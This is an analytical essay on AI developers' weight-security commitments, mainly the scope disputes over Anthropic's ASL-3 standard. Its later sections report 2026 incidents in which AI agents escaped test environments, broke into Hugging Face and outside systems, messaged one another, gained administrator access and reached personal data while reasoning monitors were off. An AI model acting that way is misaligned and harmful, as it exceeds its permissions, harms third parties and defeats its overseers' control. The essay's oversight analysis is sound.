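Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set a loose security goal and listed fairly specific measures. The company would harden its security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. It would store weights centrally, let staff reach them only through managed interfaces, require more than one party for sensitive steps and limit how many queries each account could send. It also promised a fuller list after RAND published its report. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic had not produced the list when it rewrote the policy that October.

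In the October 2024 rewrite, Anthropic replaced most of these specifics with a requirement to be highly protected against named groups of attackers. It explained in the changelog that it wanted to be able to adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. The change was reasonable in some ways. Outsiders lost a list they could check but gained a much clearer statement of whom the company had to stop. The old list might also have committed Anthropic to measures that proved a poor use of its engineers' time.

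When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it had added more than 100 controls, but it described only some of them. One requires employees who need access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called this control preliminary and hoped to lower the limits over time, until a thief could hardly take a whole model before someone noticed. It also said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Exceptions are normal in a large company, but an outsider who doesn't know which ones the company allows can't tell an approved exception from a breach.

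In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic also stopped listing controls for future levels of capability because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

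If a criminal gang stole the weights to demand a ransom, Anthropic would have failed to withstand an attacker that its 2025 standard covered. Under the newer wording, it could argue that the gang had no interest in biological weapons and that the theft had barely raised the risk of a catastrophe. That might be correct, though it would be less convincing if the gang could sell copies to others.

In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections or replace them with equally robust ones. It also says it will apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses if its models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. But version 3.4 no longer lists which attackers the protections are meant to stop, so readers have to work out what "equally robust" means from the 2025 documents, which describe only some of the controls.

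The policy is weaker on outcomes. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry recommendation for this level but does not guarantee that it will. The recommendation mentions only precautions against "opportunistic theft", which seems closer to SL2, or Anthropic's own ASL-2, than to the 2025 standard of stopping most attackers.

### Five questions to ask about a suspected breach

Because the wording changes so much between companies and editions, it helps to take a suspected breach in steps.

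1. **Which version applied?** The relevant text is the one in force on the day of the lapse, whatever the company promised before or after.
2. **Which models and locations did it cover?** A company may have copies of the weights in training clusters, research systems, its own internal tools, the servers that answer customers, and a partner's data centre. In version 2.2, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 criteria to all relevant models, including those on a partner's systems. A model that had not reached the capability threshold did not need the same protection.
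3. **Which attackers were in scope?** If a gap could help only a state that targeted Anthropic specifically, it would not break ASL-3 as Anthropic wrote it in 2025. But many gaps help several kinds of attacker at once.
4. **Which controls had to exist and work?** The framework may name them. If it names only an outcome, someone has to work out which controls the company was relying on to achieve it, usually from internal documents.
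5. **By what date?** Companies often need time to install new protections. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to use interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network. If it could not protect the weights adequately even that way, it said it would delete them. Version 3.4 has no such rule.

Once these questions have answers, it is possible to say what kind of breach occurred, if any. There are five main kinds, which a limit on outgoing data can illustrate:

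- **Missing control.** The framework requires a limit, but the company never installed it or has switched it off.
- **Ineffective control.** The limit is on, but is so generous that a thief could copy the whole model in an afternoon.
- **Uncovered location.** The limit works in the main data centre, while researchers have another copy of the weights on a system without one.
- **Late implementation.** The company installs a good limit three weeks after the framework required it.
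- **False or missing documentation.** The company reports that the limit covers every system without having checked, or can't produce the records its framework requires.

A single lapse can be more than one kind of breach. False documentation deserves its own category because a company's records can be true or false whether its security is good or poor. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to write a report arguing that it had met the standard, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. Skipping that approval would have broken the policy even if nobody could have stolen the weights.

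### Twenty days without a second approver

The invented case in the earlier sections involved a rule that was off for months across the whole company. Now suppose a smaller lapse at a company that stores a full copy of its newest model on each of 12 clusters, or groups of linked servers. Since January, its framework has required two people to approve any access to the weights. On 3 June an engineer switches the rule off on one cluster to fix a fault. A colleague switches it back on 20 days later, and nobody steals anything in that time.

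The framework did not change in June, so there is no dispute about which version applies. It covers every copy of the model, including the one on this cluster. It requires protection against criminal groups and ordinary employees, but not against state hackers who target the company or employees who work with the weights. The rule had been compulsory for five months, and the framework makes no exception for repairs.

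If the tier is a list of controls, the company broke it on 3 June, because the control was missing in a place where the framework required it. This was a breach even though the lapse accounts for only 20 of the year's 4,380 cluster-days (12 × 365). Compliance for the other 99.5 per cent may be a reason to treat the breach as minor, but the percentage makes the lapse sound safer than it was, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

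If the tier requires an outcome, whether the company met it depends on what other protections stood between an in-scope attacker and the weights. The missing approval would have helped a criminal outside the company who had stolen the login of an employee who works with the weights, and criminals are in scope. The company could therefore argue only weakly that the rule exists to stop dishonest employees with such access, who are out of scope. One reason Anthropic gives for its own two-party rule is that it makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

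The company has a better defence if it also limited outgoing data. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave the cluster. A thief would need 100 days to copy everything and could have taken only a fifth of the weights in the 20 days before the rule came back on. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would cut the time to 25 days, which is still too long, but not by much. If nobody could bypass the limit and the company would have noticed the traffic, it probably still achieved the outcome. With a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, the thief could have taken the full weights in exactly 20 days or the compressed version in five. The company would then have to rely on its monitoring alone, and its claim to withstand criminal groups would be doubtful.

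The answer is different under wording like that of Anthropic's version 3.4, which lets the company depart from the protections in its Risk Report as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. The policy also says Anthropic should make a strong attempt to ensure that changes do not significantly increase risk, but this applies only to ongoing changes. If the company in the example had described the two-person rule in its last Risk Report and disclosed the lapse in the next one, it would have a good case that it had followed the policy. A critic could answer that the protections were less robust for 20 days than the company had promised. The company would reply that it had promised to maintain them "over time", and that a short repair on one cluster does not break that promise.

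The table shows how the verdict changes with the facts.

| What else was true | List of controls | Outcome | Wording like version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit was 10 gigabytes a day, and it worked | Broken | Probably met | Met if the company tracks the lapse and reports it where noteworthy |
| Nothing limited outgoing data | Broken | Probably broken, unless other controls would have stopped a thief | Arguably broken even if reported, because protection fell so far |
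| The framework allowed written exceptions for repairs, and the company followed the procedure | Met | Depends on the remaining controls | Met on the same terms as in the first row |
| The company certified on 10 June that the rule was on everywhere | Broken, with false documentation as well | The protection may have been adequate, but the record was false | Broken if the false statement was in a Risk Report and the company left it uncorrected |

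An outsider could reach the first verdict in the list column from the framework's text and the cluster's settings for June. For the outcome column, they would also need to know the model's size, the limit on outgoing data, whether anyone could bypass that limit, and how quickly the company's staff respond to alarms. Companies have good reason to keep most of this secret, since a thief could use it too.

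## Did Anthropic break its ASL-3 security standard in 2025?

Two critics argued in 2025 that Anthropic might be failing to meet its ASL-3 Security Standard. In May, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, suspected that the company had loosened the standard because it could not meet the old one. In November, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic could not protect copies of its models in other companies' data centres as well as it had promised. Neither claimed that anyone had stolen a model, and neither could prove a breach from public documents. Both disputes depend largely on whom Anthropic meant by "insiders".

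### A footnote changed eight days before a release

Anthropic put version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 14 May 2025. On 22 May it announced the ASL-3 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

The list of attackers that the standard should withstand included "internal employees" both before and after the change. Anthropic changed only the footnote to those words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) said the company would mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee secretly working for a foreign government.

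Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy divided insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A "basic" insider has no permanent or temporary access, while a "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope. The labels describe access rather than skill, so an engineer with no hacking skills who can log in to those systems counts as sophisticated.

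| Who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic recruiter without access to the systems, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| An Anthropic engineer with access who wants to sell the weights | In scope, as part of "most insider risk" | Out of scope |
| An Anthropic engineer with access who works for a foreign state | Out of scope if "highly sophisticated" | Out of scope |
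| A technician at a cloud provider who can reach the machines | Not specifically mentioned | Disputed |

In its public changelog, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that required ASL-3 security. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. For models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it mainly worried that the models would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

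Greenblatt found neither reason convincing. A thief might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and then sell or leak it, giving far more people access than the thief had intended. A model that could do a junior researcher's job could also speed up AI research at a less careful company or in a hostile country. ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, which Anthropic had set at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. He was more sympathetic to the argument about biological weapons than to the one about research.

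He also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these employees and still stop organised criminals, because criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. A company with no defence against the engineer may have little against someone using the engineer's account, though Anthropic's two-person approval rule helps with both.

### Was Anthropic out of compliance before the change?

Greenblatt was suspicious mainly because of the timing. He asked why Anthropic would lower the standard days before the release if the protections it had ready already met the old one. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold, so he thought the company might have been in breach until the new footnote took effect.

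Greenblatt offered several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. It could have deleted copies of the weights outside its most secure storage until the policy changed. A late security review might have found a weakness that the company covered with stopgaps. Or Anthropic might have decided that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May, in which case the old footnote never applied to the model. Greenblatt hoped this last explanation was wrong, because it would mean that the company decided no more than eight days before the release.

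Parts of Anthropic's own account support a less suspicious reading. After releasing the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for the next one before it knew whether they were necessary. Early work on the protections therefore doesn't show that the old standard was already compulsory. Karnofsky later recalled that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered employees with access to the weights, which suggests that the company wanted to settle what it meant. But it chose the weaker requirement, just before the company had to comply.

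Anthropic could resolve most of this question by publishing the date on which it could no longer rule out the threshold and its assessment of its security against the version 2.1 footnote on that date. Without them, Greenblatt's suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Even if he is right, the breach may have lasted only a few days. He did not think weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a grave danger in itself, and he considered other companies' security commitments worse. He was more concerned that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word about its security.

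### Habryka's argument about cloud providers

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run them in their own data centres. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Habryka concluded that Anthropic's security can be no better than that of these providers. He published the piece on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, a month or two after sending the company an early version of his argument.

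His argument has five steps, and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Premise | Kind of evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 must withstand corporate espionage teams | Text of the policy | Certain: Anthropic lists them as in scope |
| This includes teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Interpretation of the text | Disputed: the list makes no exception for partners, but other exclusions may cover them |
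| Claude's weights are in these companies' ordinary data centres | Public fact, plus an inference | Strong that the weights are there, given the many regions where the providers offer Claude; weaker that the sites have no special protection |
| A senior executive could give such a team physical access to the machines | Estimate | Plausible, but it depends on contracts and controls that are not public |
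| The team could then copy the weights without great difficulty | Estimate | Disputed, with no public test either way |

If all five steps are true, Anthropic had not met its standard, even if no provider ever tried such a theft. Habryka put "probably" in his title because the last two steps are estimates. He pointed out that Anthropic had published recommendations for protecting models on machines others control, and that most of these were not standard practice in data centres. This is relevant evidence, but Anthropic could have had its own suppliers adopt the measures before recommending them to the whole industry.

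The second step is also weaker than Habryka acknowledged. Besides insiders, Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. Habryka replied that the theft he described would need no such attack, and that a list with room for Amazon and Google would have to be much longer than ten. But Anthropic defined these groups by what they can do, whatever method they use in a particular theft. Google has state-level resources and a well-known team that finds undiscovered flaws, so it arguably fits. Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion also applies to Google, which has its own frontier models and would gain little extra ability to do harm by stealing Claude. This may be Anthropic's best defence based on the policy's wording, at least for Google, but its employees did not use it in the public exchange.

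In a postscript, Habryka added a more serious suspicion that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and that many ordinary attackers might now be able to reach the weights. If so, Anthropic would be in breach on any reading of the standard, which plainly covers outside criminals. But Habryka said he was "really not confident" of this, and his only evidence was Microsoft's general reputation.

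He wanted to know whether Anthropic's policy meant anything, so that people would not rely on it if it didn't. He did not call the company's arrangement reckless. He had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious, and he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world.

### "No different" and "out of scope"

Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied on the forum that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and that cloud environments were "no different". He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named, and that he would have agreed it was in violation if it had made any. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

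Anthropic's earlier documents support part of this. Its May report on the new protections, published six months before Habryka's argument, listed attacks on cloud providers among the threats Anthropic had considered. Anthropic also required partners to have equivalent controls, including logs, penetration tests, approval for access and "insider threat protections". However, a provider runs these controls itself, and Habryka was asking what would happen if the provider's own leadership wanted to get around them.

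Habryka asked Clinton whether Anthropic was confident that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support, and agreed that such confidence would put the company in compliance. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record. This makes Clinton's first reply less reassuring than it sounded, because Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere even if that standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders.

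Holden Karnofsky wrote that Habryka's scenario was out of scope and that the May update made this clear. He also doubted that the scenario was realistic. He did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executives' approval, or that executives would agree to such theft until AI was far more capable. He was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic thieves was enough to address that threat.

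Habryka thought it about 50 per cent likely that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about 6 per cent likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The 6 per cent estimate matters to how dangerous the gap is, but much less to whether it exists, because Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, not merely to choose partners unlikely to have one.

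### Who is an insider?

Karnofsky's defence works only if people at a cloud provider can count as Anthropic insiders. Habryka said that everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic. If it included anyone Anthropic sends a model to, he argued, the company could give unprotected weights to the head of a rival technology company without breaking its policy. Karnofsky answered that a theft by someone outside the policy's scope would still be a security incident. That is true, but it doesn't answer Habryka's complaint, because the policy still wouldn't have required Anthropic to prevent the theft.

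Karnofsky cited guidance on insider threats from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defines an insider by authorised access or knowledge, not by employer. People with authorised access do pose similar problems wherever they work, because access controls do little to stop someone who already has access. RAND's report, which another participant searched for the word "insider", gives mixed support for this definition. It lists company employees as an example of insiders, which leaves room for others, but almost everywhere it mentions only employees.

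Anthropic's text favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached its definition of basic and sophisticated insiders to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners' environments under a separate heading. But it also required partners to have insider threat protections, presumably against their own staff, so it did not use "insider" consistently. An ordinary reader of version 2.2 would still probably take the word to mean someone inside Anthropic. Habryka was about 75 per cent confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. He had consulted perhaps 5 to 15 people and a few chatbots, which is weak evidence because he chose whom to ask and how to describe the problem.

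### Fifty people or three thousand

The definition also determines how many people the standard leaves out. Habryka and the people he asked had assumed that there were about 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders. He estimated that there would be 2,000 to 3,000 if the group included everyone at the providers who could get access to the relevant machines.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft each year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one attempt is about 1 per cent. With 3,000 people, it is about 26 per cent. Most attempts might fail, especially those by people who can touch a machine but can't read what is on it. But a standard that excludes all 3,000 people from the threats it covers would not require Anthropic to stop any of these attempts.

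Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and he thought that fewer people met the definition outside the company than inside it. If he was right, and Habryka was right that 50 to 100 people inside met it, the total would be below 200. But Habryka's lower figure isn't reliable either, because Anthropic has not confirmed it and Greenblatt had guessed in May that the definition might cover a large share of the company's technical staff.

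Habryka and Karnofsky were counting different groups. Anthropic's footnote referred to "access to systems that process model weights", and Habryka counted the people who could access those systems. Karnofsky meant people with permission to access the weights themselves. When Habryka pointed out the difference, Karnofsky acknowledged it and said he had asked around but was still not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

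His narrower definition makes the excluded group much smaller, but it also weakens his first defence. A technician who can reach the machine but has no permission to access the weights no longer counts as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic has to be protected against that technician. Karnofsky agreed that such people were in scope and said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. But he said the assessment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security. Habryka still thought this protection unlikely, and the exchange ended there.

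| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | People excluded | What Anthropic must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff with access to the systems (Habryka's reading) | 50 to 100, on Habryka's estimate | That nobody at a provider could steal the weights, even with an executive's help, unless another exclusion applies |
| Anyone with access to the systems, including providers' staff | 2,000 to 3,000, on Habryka's estimate | Nothing about these people |
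| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's reading) | No figure; mostly Anthropic staff, according to Karnofsky | That people who can reach the machines but lack permission could not steal the weights |

It is also unclear whether the standard requires Anthropic to withstand the executives in Habryka's scenario. On Karnofsky's reading, the heads of the cloud companies are out of scope if they have authorised access to the weights, though a team acting on their orders might not be. If they don't have that access, Anthropic has to withstand both. Habryka was surprised that anyone at the providers had authorised access, and Anthropic has not said publicly who does.

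### What the public record can settle

Anthropic certainly weakened the standard in May, because version 2.2 removed dishonest engineers with access from the scope set in version 2.1. It is also fairly clear that version 2.2 was poorly worded, since one of Anthropic's senior employees misread it.

The published evidence is not enough to tell whether Anthropic broke the standard in November. Habryka has the better reading of "insider", but a breach also requires that a provider's team could have copied the weights in practice, and neither he nor Anthropic published evidence on this. Clinton and Karnofsky know more about the company's security than Habryka does, but they have an interest in defending it, and Karnofsky acknowledged the limits of his knowledge. An investigator would need Anthropic's contracts with the providers, the list of people with access, and the results of tests that assumed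 a hostile provider.

Under Anthropic's own rules, the company may not have been in breach even if most outsiders read the text as Habryka did. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic said that where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive. If either had decided that providers' staff counted as insiders, that would have settled the matter inside the company. This rule is practical, because someone has to interpret the policy while disputes are unresolved, but it also lets the company choose the reading under which it complies. No outside authority could overrule Anthropic in 2025 by enforcing the framework directly, because California's duty to follow a published framework began only in January 2026.

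Looking back on its policy in February 2026, Anthropic said that implementing the ASL-3 standard "did prove feasible". This was the company's own assessment. Whether it is true for the copies in the cloud depends on which attackers the standard covered.

### Did later documents clarify the cloud question?

To fix the wording, Habryka preferred that Anthropic add an explicit exception for the major cloud providers. Failing that, he suggested it use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider" in the policy. Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising the wording in the next version. Anthropic had also written in version 2.2 that it would aim to clear up unintentional ambiguities in its next update.

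Anthropic next updated the policy in February 2026, when it rewrote it completely. It mentions neither insiders nor cloud providers in its public log entries for versions 3.0 to 3.3. By version 3.4, the disputed wording and the list of attackers were gone, but readers still have to go back to the May 2025 footnote to find out whether the protections cover a cloud provider's technician. The rewrite did fit another of Karnofsky's conclusions from the exchange, that including so much specific detail in the policy was probably a mistake.

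Anthropic's Risk Reports are a more natural place to look for an answer. Its February report, *Risk Report* (2026), has one appendix on the ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels and another of about two pages on model weight security. Anthropic redacted the entire appendix between them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report's appendix on weight security changed largely because the models had become better at hacking. There is no clear sign that either report resolved the dispute. To resolve it, Anthropic would have to list its controls and state whether it expects them to hold against the companies that own the machines.

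## Does a security incident prove that a tier was broken?

A security incident does not by itself prove that a tier was broken. An incident occurs when a person or an AI agent gains access to something a company meant to keep out of reach. A company breaches a security tier when its protection falls short of what it promised. A thief may therefore succeed against a company that has kept all its promises. A company can also breach a tier without an incident. Ryan Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic might have fallen short of its security standard, though neither knew of any theft.

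In the summer of 2025, a state hacking group that specifically targeted Anthropic could have copied Claude Opus 4 without putting the company in breach, because the ASL-3 Security Standard left such groups out of scope. Even a theft by an in-scope attacker wouldn't prove a breach. RAND's security levels describe likelihoods rather than guarantees, so a criminal syndicate will sometimes defeat a system that meets SL3. Conversely, a company that has switched off half its controls may go years without an incident because no capable attacker targets it, or it may suffer a theft and not notice.

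### What was lost?

The term "security incident" covers many different events, and most of them have little to do with the security of model weights, so it helps to ask first what the company lost.

| What was lost | Promises it bears on | Case from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Security tiers such as ASL-3 | No publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights |
| Access to a restricted model | Limits on who may use the model, safeguards against misuse | An xAI employee exposed a key to dozens of private models (2025) |
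| Source code or other secrets | General security; a tier only if the secret helps a thief reach the weights | A US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets (2026) |
| Outputs used to copy a model's abilities | Terms of use, monitoring of customers | Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude (2026) |
| Containment of an AI agent | Safeguards against misaligned models, security of test environments | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (2026) |

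As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest cases are older and involved less capable models. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of one of its models. Both leaks began with people the developer had trusted with a copy. CBS News reports that Anthropic has warned investors of a similar risk, that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data. An employee who gave in to that pressure would have been outside the scope of ASL-3, as worded in May 2025, if they had access to the systems that process weights.

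The xAI key was on the code-sharing site GitHub for about two months, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs. Anyone who found it could have sent questions to the models but could not have copied them, and xAI could end that access by cancelling the key. The leak was a lapse in access control and did not expose the model weights.

In 2022 the Google engineer, Linwei Ding, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and software, and Google did not find out until late 2023. He had authorised access to the files, as insiders usually do. The case is a good reason to doubt that a large company would notice every theft quickly, but it does not show that Google failed to protect its weights.

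Distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs, is the most awkward case for the tiers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on the answers. If this is right, the three companies got some of what a thief would want from the weights, without Claude's safeguards. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a tier that covers only theft of weights would not have been broken.

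### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. One team noticed some of this in late May. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought the service down, but the leaders in charge did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signals that OpenAI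 missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's own investigation had found, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

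Other agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's network. By 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster and had reached secrets stored in the cloud. This part of the episode bears most directly on weight security. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products, but does not say in its summary whether the agents could have reached any model's weights from the cluster. The cluster supported the tests' virtual machines, so it may not have held any weights. Still, if agents that started inside a sealed test environment could become administrators, a criminal group with a similar foothold might have done the same. An incident can therefore be evidence about the attackers a tier covers, even if no tier covers the kind of attacker that caused it.

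Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor, told Conger in *Autonomous Threat* that OpenAI did not seem to have built an adequate test environment. She said this shortly after the first disclosure and was mostly inferring it from the escape. A month later, OpenAI in effect replied that it had tested the environment and that the agents had used previously unknown flaws, which can defeat competent engineers. But it also found that the automated monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That evidence supports Mulligan's conclusion well, though the escape alone would not have established it.

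### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A company that ran tests for Anthropic had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions.

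Anthropic's S-1, as summarised in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, describes four models that reached real systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside party's system and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic told investors that it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. This account probably overlaps with the July account because the cause is the same, a partner's test environment left online, although NDTV calls these failures previously undisclosed.

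Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and two problems in the models. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

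Anthropic also says that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" to the July incidents. This narrow claim is compatible with a failure of operational security if "internal" refers to Anthropic's own networks, which the models did not need to break out of. Anthropic admits that it largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests had ended. Anthropic made those choices itself, even if a partner made the mistake with the settings. The dispute over cloud providers raised the same question of how far a company's security promises extend to work done on other companies' machines.

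### Did any framework clause cover them?

The tiers for weight security did not clearly cover any of these incidents. Nobody has reported that the agents took weights, and the attackers listed in ASL-3 were all people or organisations. Anthropic now says it must also worry about its own models hacking their way out of its systems, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats the two dangers separately. Preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the models is a security goal, while ensuring that models do not cause harm by themselves is an alignment goal, and the roadmap does not commit Anthropic to meeting either.

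The Responsible Scaling Policy might still apply through Anthropic's commitment to follow the protections in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy departures. An investigator would therefore have to check what the Risk Report in force at the time said about containing models during tests. Anthropic says its spring effort to tighten security "missed" evaluations, above all those run by third parties. If Anthropic never claimed in the Risk Report that its protections covered these evaluations, leaving them unprotected was a mistake but didn't break the commitment. In its August post, Anthropic gives no finding on whether it complied with its policy, and the independent review it wanted from METR was still only planned at that point.

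OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two clauses that fit the July events better. The first covers models with "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which OpenAI promises to halt development. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin and The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the models seemed to meet this definition. Johnston added that OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the text refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the agents used may not have been severe enough.

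This clause works differently from a security tier. If the critics are right, the incident showed that the model had crossed a threshold, and stricter duties would apply from then on. It would not by itself prove that OpenAI had broken an earlier duty, unless OpenAI should have recognised the ability sooner. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that led the attack, so it arguably did what a halt would have required for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because it was already on sale, and some of its agents had reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data. OpenAI was treating it as "High", one level below that threshold.

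OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models that had broken into another company were Critical. In August, OpenAI said that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the attack and that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The second clause, which was also at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, covers safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use. OpenAI argued then that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston pointed out that the models in July had worked on their own for days, which makes that defence much weaker. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment". The wording allows this reading, but it fits badly with the clause's purpose of catching misaligned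 models before they do damage.

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) promised to review the incident under the framework with its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. The findings it published in August contain no verdict on compliance. Instead, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework. On this account, the framework had a gap and OpenAI did not break it. That may be correct, but it is also the most convenient conclusion for OpenAI, which has not published the reasoning that would support it.

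### What does a year without a reported theft tell us?

If an incident doesn't prove a breach, the absence of incidents is even weaker evidence of compliance. An invented calculation shows how weak.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company complies with its security tier. Thieves have a 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year if the company complies, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Either way, the company detects and reports half of all thefts. A compliant company therefore reports a theft in 1 per cent of years and a non-compliant one in 5 per cent.

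If half of 200 such companies are compliant, then in a typical year 99 of the compliant companies and 95 of the others report nothing. A quiet year therefore raises an outsider's estimate of the probability that a company is compliant from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent (99 in 194). Ten quiet years in a row would raise it only to about 60 per cent, even if the company's security stayed the same throughout.

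A reported theft is much more informative. It is strong evidence of a breach, though well short of proof. Six of the 200 companies report a theft, and only one of those six is compliant, so a report lowers the probability of compliance from 50 to about 17 per cent.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed assumption | Probability of compliance after a quiet year | Probability of compliance after a reported theft |
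|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 17% |
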